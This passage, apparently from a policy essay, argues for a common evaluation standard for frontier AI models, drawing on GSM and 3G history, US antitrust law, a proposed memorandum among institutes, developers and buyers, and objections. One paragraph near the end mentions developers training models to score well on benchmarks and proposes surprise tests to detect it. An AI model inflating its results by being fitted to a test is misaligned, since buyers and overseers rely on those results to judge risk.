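Patents seem to matter little for AI evaluation. An institute can usually write a test without using anything a developer owns, so no company has the veto that Qualcomm and Ericsson held over 3G. But a developer can refuse access to its model. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually grant deeper access through private contracts, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the findings. A refusal affects only one company's results, but if that company has the most capable model, the standard isn't applied to the model it matters most to test.

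Owners of secret test questions also have some power, because a private test can't become a common one unless its owner lets other laboratories run it. The NSA, for example, is unlikely to share its classified benchmark. But another team can often write a substitute test, which is impossible with an essential patent.

A rule modelled on ETSI's patent policy could address both problems. Before a test entered the standard, its owner would promise to let any accredited laboratory run it on fair terms. Developers would make a similar promise about access to their models. The rule would need to define "fair" more carefully than ETSI's policy, which left its meaning to the courts.

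Developers already test their models differently. On SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test with 500 tasks, OpenAI long reported results for 477, while Anthropic first used 489 and later all 500. A model that solves 80% of the 477 could score anywhere from 76% to 81% on the full set, depending on how it does on the other 23. These habits are cheap to change. Even if each retest cost as much as the most expensive GPT-6 Astra run that ARC Prize published, retesting ten older models would cost less than $500,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of a mobile network.

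Safety frameworks may be harder to change. These are companies' own rules on which dangerous abilities to test for and what to do if a model has them. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares them with international risk management standards and finds that the two converge in some respects and diverge in others. California already requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. As more laws and contracts refer to these frameworks, each company will have more reason to defend its own version. Faveri and colleagues conclude from their case studies that joining up entrenched systems takes considerably more effort than agreeing early, so AI's advantage over 3G here may not last.

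### What competition law allows

Europe's telephone operators could plan together in 1987 because most did not compete for customers. AI developers compete with each other for customers, and many of the leading ones are American, so American antitrust law limits what they may agree on.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever the reason. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead lists joint testing and open technical standards among the kinds of cooperation that could improve safety. A coordinated pause is a harder case, because a court could see it as an agreement to restrict output.

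Developers that agree on how to measure a model's hacking ability still compete on price, quality and release dates. If they also agree not to release any model above a certain score, their agreement looks much more like a pause. Competition law therefore pushes developers towards agreeing on a measurement standard and leaving the limit to public authorities. The payoff table supports the same division.

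Existing law offers some protection. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts judge qualifying joint research by the rule of reason, and a successful plaintiff may recover only its actual losses instead of three times that amount. The act does not cover agreements that restrict output. Companies can also ask the Department of Justice to comment on a plan in advance through a "business review". The three manufacturers that wanted to develop GSM equipment together similarly submitted their agreement to the European Commission.

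Lawyers disagree about how much room this leaves for companies to cooperate. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks they have more than the public argument over a waiver suggests. Just Security reports that in-house lawyers won't let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies about security because the law is too unclear. Both may be right, since a cautious lawyer will forbid many things that a court would allow. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only those already on the market, and Felstead suspects that fear of regulators was one reason.

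Official guidance would help, but the agencies withdrew theirs in December 2024. In February 2026 they asked for comments on a replacement, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, urged them to include a safe harbour for work on AI safety and security. The agencies were still revising the guidance in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

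In his September essay, Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Six days after the essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal agreement to slow development. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down by itself or ask for regulation. Their case is about the pace of development, so it poses little direct threat to a common test, but it will probably make company lawyers more nervous.

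Officials have shown little sympathy for an antitrust exemption. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission doubted the sincerity of companies that want both regulation and antitrust protection, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. In October the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. An exemption may be no easier to get in Europe, since Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* suggests that the EU's top enforcer sees competition as a safeguard.

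The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill from July, would exempt only agreements whose exclusive purpose is to reduce certain security risks, such as a backdoor in a model or manipulated training data. A general evaluation standard would probably go beyond that purpose.

Shared AI evaluation may not need an antitrust exemption anyway. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published the views of a panel of antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance, and one thought a standards organisation could deal with safety under current law. Another pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". The panel was asked about slowing the rollout of new capabilities, so its members would presumably worry less about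 a common test. Developers could reduce the remaining risk by opening the standards body to competitors, publishing its methods, keeping prices and release dates out of its meetings, and asking for a business review before they start.

### A memorandum on AI evaluation

A memorandum on AI evaluation could borrow the structure of the 1987 document and correct some of its weaknesses. Government institutes would promise to test by a common protocol, developers would promise to give the institutes access to every new frontier model before release, and large buyers would promise to ask for the resulting report. The memorandum would take effect only once enough parties had signed, for example five institutes and the developers of three of the five most capable models. Like the 30 votes required in 1987, this threshold would ensure that no party had to act alone before the others committed.

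The signatories would set a start date, perhaps 1 January 2028, after which every new frontier model would need a common report. GSM opened late partly because equipment for testing phones wasn't ready. The institutes should therefore spend 2027 trying out their tools on models already on the market, and postpone the start if laboratories can't reproduce one another's results.

The core protocol would fix which settings to record, how to count refusals and repeated attempts, and how to calculate the margin of error. It would require one score with a standard harness and one with the developer's own. As the Network recommends, testers would also write down their planned experiments and draft the report before they received the model, which would make it harder to drop an unwelcome result later. The first version would cover tests that software can mark, plus any agent tests that laboratories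 had reproduced, and would set no pass mark.

All laboratories would use the same test rig, made up of open software, a set of private questions and a few open-weight reference models with known scores. A laboratory would have to reproduce those scores before its own results counted. If a reference model normally scores 62%, give or take 4 points, a laboratory that gets 70% for it would have to find out why.

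Each signatory would accept a qualified laboratory's result as a measurement, but could still reach its own conclusion about the risk. Countries could add secret tests of their own. A second laboratory would repeat a sixth of the tests to discourage leniency. With these repeats, the 12 models in the earlier example would need 14 tests instead of 60.

The method would change once a year, and the questions would change whenever they had leaked or become too easy. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) says that formal standards typically go five years between revisions, which is far too long for AI. The Network suggests version numbers that distinguish a redesign from an addition or a corrected error. A reader could then see whether two scores came from the same design.

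A signatory could leave with six months' notice, but would lose the right to call its results common reports. A laboratory that broke the protocol would lose its accreditation. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" for this kind of supervision, whose standards a government would approve. A developer that withheld access would face a public notice and could lose sales to the buyers that had signed. Heavier sanctions and any limit on how dangerous a released model may be would have to come from the law.

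SAFA could do part of this work, but as planned it would start with three suppliers and no buyers or governments, the parties with the most reason to insist on a reliable test.

### Two other designs

Governments could instead recognise a family of methods, as the ITU did with IMT-2000, and accept any method that met certain minimum requirements. The EU's code of practice already works somewhat like this. It requires model evaluations to be reproducible and to have internal validity (roughly, nothing in the test distorts the result) and external validity (roughly, the result also holds outside the laboratory). Many different methods could meet these requirements.

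A family of standards would be easier to negotiate than a single standard, because the United States could keep its classified tests and China could take part using its own methods. But minimum requirements can end up so low that everything passes, as all sixteen 3G proposals did. Buyers would then see the same label on test results they can't compare.

Reference models would reduce this problem. Suppose method A gives a reference model 60 points and method B gives it 45. A new model that scores 55 by method A is then weaker than the reference, while one that scores 50 by method B is stronger, even though 50 is the lower score. This comparison works only if both methods measure roughly the same ability.

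The third design is a partnership of standards bodies that write a single specification, as in 3GPP. Galmar suggests that 3GPP's partners could lead the technical work for AI. They are seven standards bodies from Europe, the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and India, and industry associations also take part. China's membership is an advantage over the International Network, which China has not joined.

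Galmar also recognizes that 3GPP missed the social risks of 3G. He can't recall reading any document about them, and the main concerns at the time were health hazards from radio waves. He never anticipated widespread smartphone addiction. An AI partnership made up only of engineers and companies could easily miss similar harms, so it would need members from outside the industry.

A partnership writes a specification but doesn't commit anyone to use it. For GSM, the committee wrote the specification and the operators promised to use it, and the work could be divided the same way for AI evaluation. Willing countries and companies could sign a memorandum first, and a partnership could take over the specification once the methods had settled. A family of standards, as in 3G, is a reasonable fallback for governments that won't give up their own tests.

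### The case against one standard

The most obvious danger is that a standard locks in weak methods too early. The EU's INSPIRE directive of 2007 set common rules for environmental data when most datasets were static. Faveri and colleagues describe how poorly those rules fit live sensors and machine learning, so that the Netherlands had to build costly converters for its air-quality data. They also recall that the internet's TCP/IP protocols, developed by engineers who valued working software, beat the rival OSI model, which came from a formal, top-down process.

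Yearly releases would answer part of this objection. Faveri and colleagues cite NanoDefine, a European project on identifying nanomaterials, whose software could take in new methods and later accommodated a revised official definition. But a yearly revision doesn't make an immature method reliable. Tests that laboratories can't yet reproduce should stay out of the standard, even if they deal with the most serious risks.

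If contracts depend on a standard, developers will also be tempted to train their models for it. They already do this with popular benchmarks, and a common test would raise the reward. It helps to keep the questions private and replace them often. Evaluators could also give each model a surprise test of equal difficulty. If it scored 90% on the standard questions and 70% on the new ones, buyers should trust the 70%. Even so, a developer can train for the general style of a test without seeing any of the questions, and no protocol fully prevents that.

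Others worry that the largest developers would use a standard to keep competitors out. Li reports this fear about SAFA, especially for developers of open models, who might struggle to take part in writing the rules. The tests should therefore apply only to the most capable models, and the software should be free. Public institutes could test small developers' models at no charge. That would remove much of the cost, though large companies would still have more staff to send to meetings.

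Different evaluators may also catch different faults, and this objection should shape the design most. Suppose each of three evaluators has a 30% chance of missing a fault. If they work independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3³ = 2.7%. If they all follow one protocol that makes them miss the same faults, the chance stays at 30%.

The common protocol should therefore take up only part of an evaluator's time. Suppose all three evaluators run the common test, which misses the fault 30% of the time, and each then tries a method of its own. Because they have less time for their own methods, each of these misses the fault half the time. If the methods are independent, the chance that everyone misses the fault is 0.3 × 0.5³, or about 4%. Buyers would still get comparable numbers, but the chance of missing a fault would be slightly higher. Evaluators who share training, tools and favourite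 attacks are less independent than this assumes, so institutes should seek out people who work differently when hiring.
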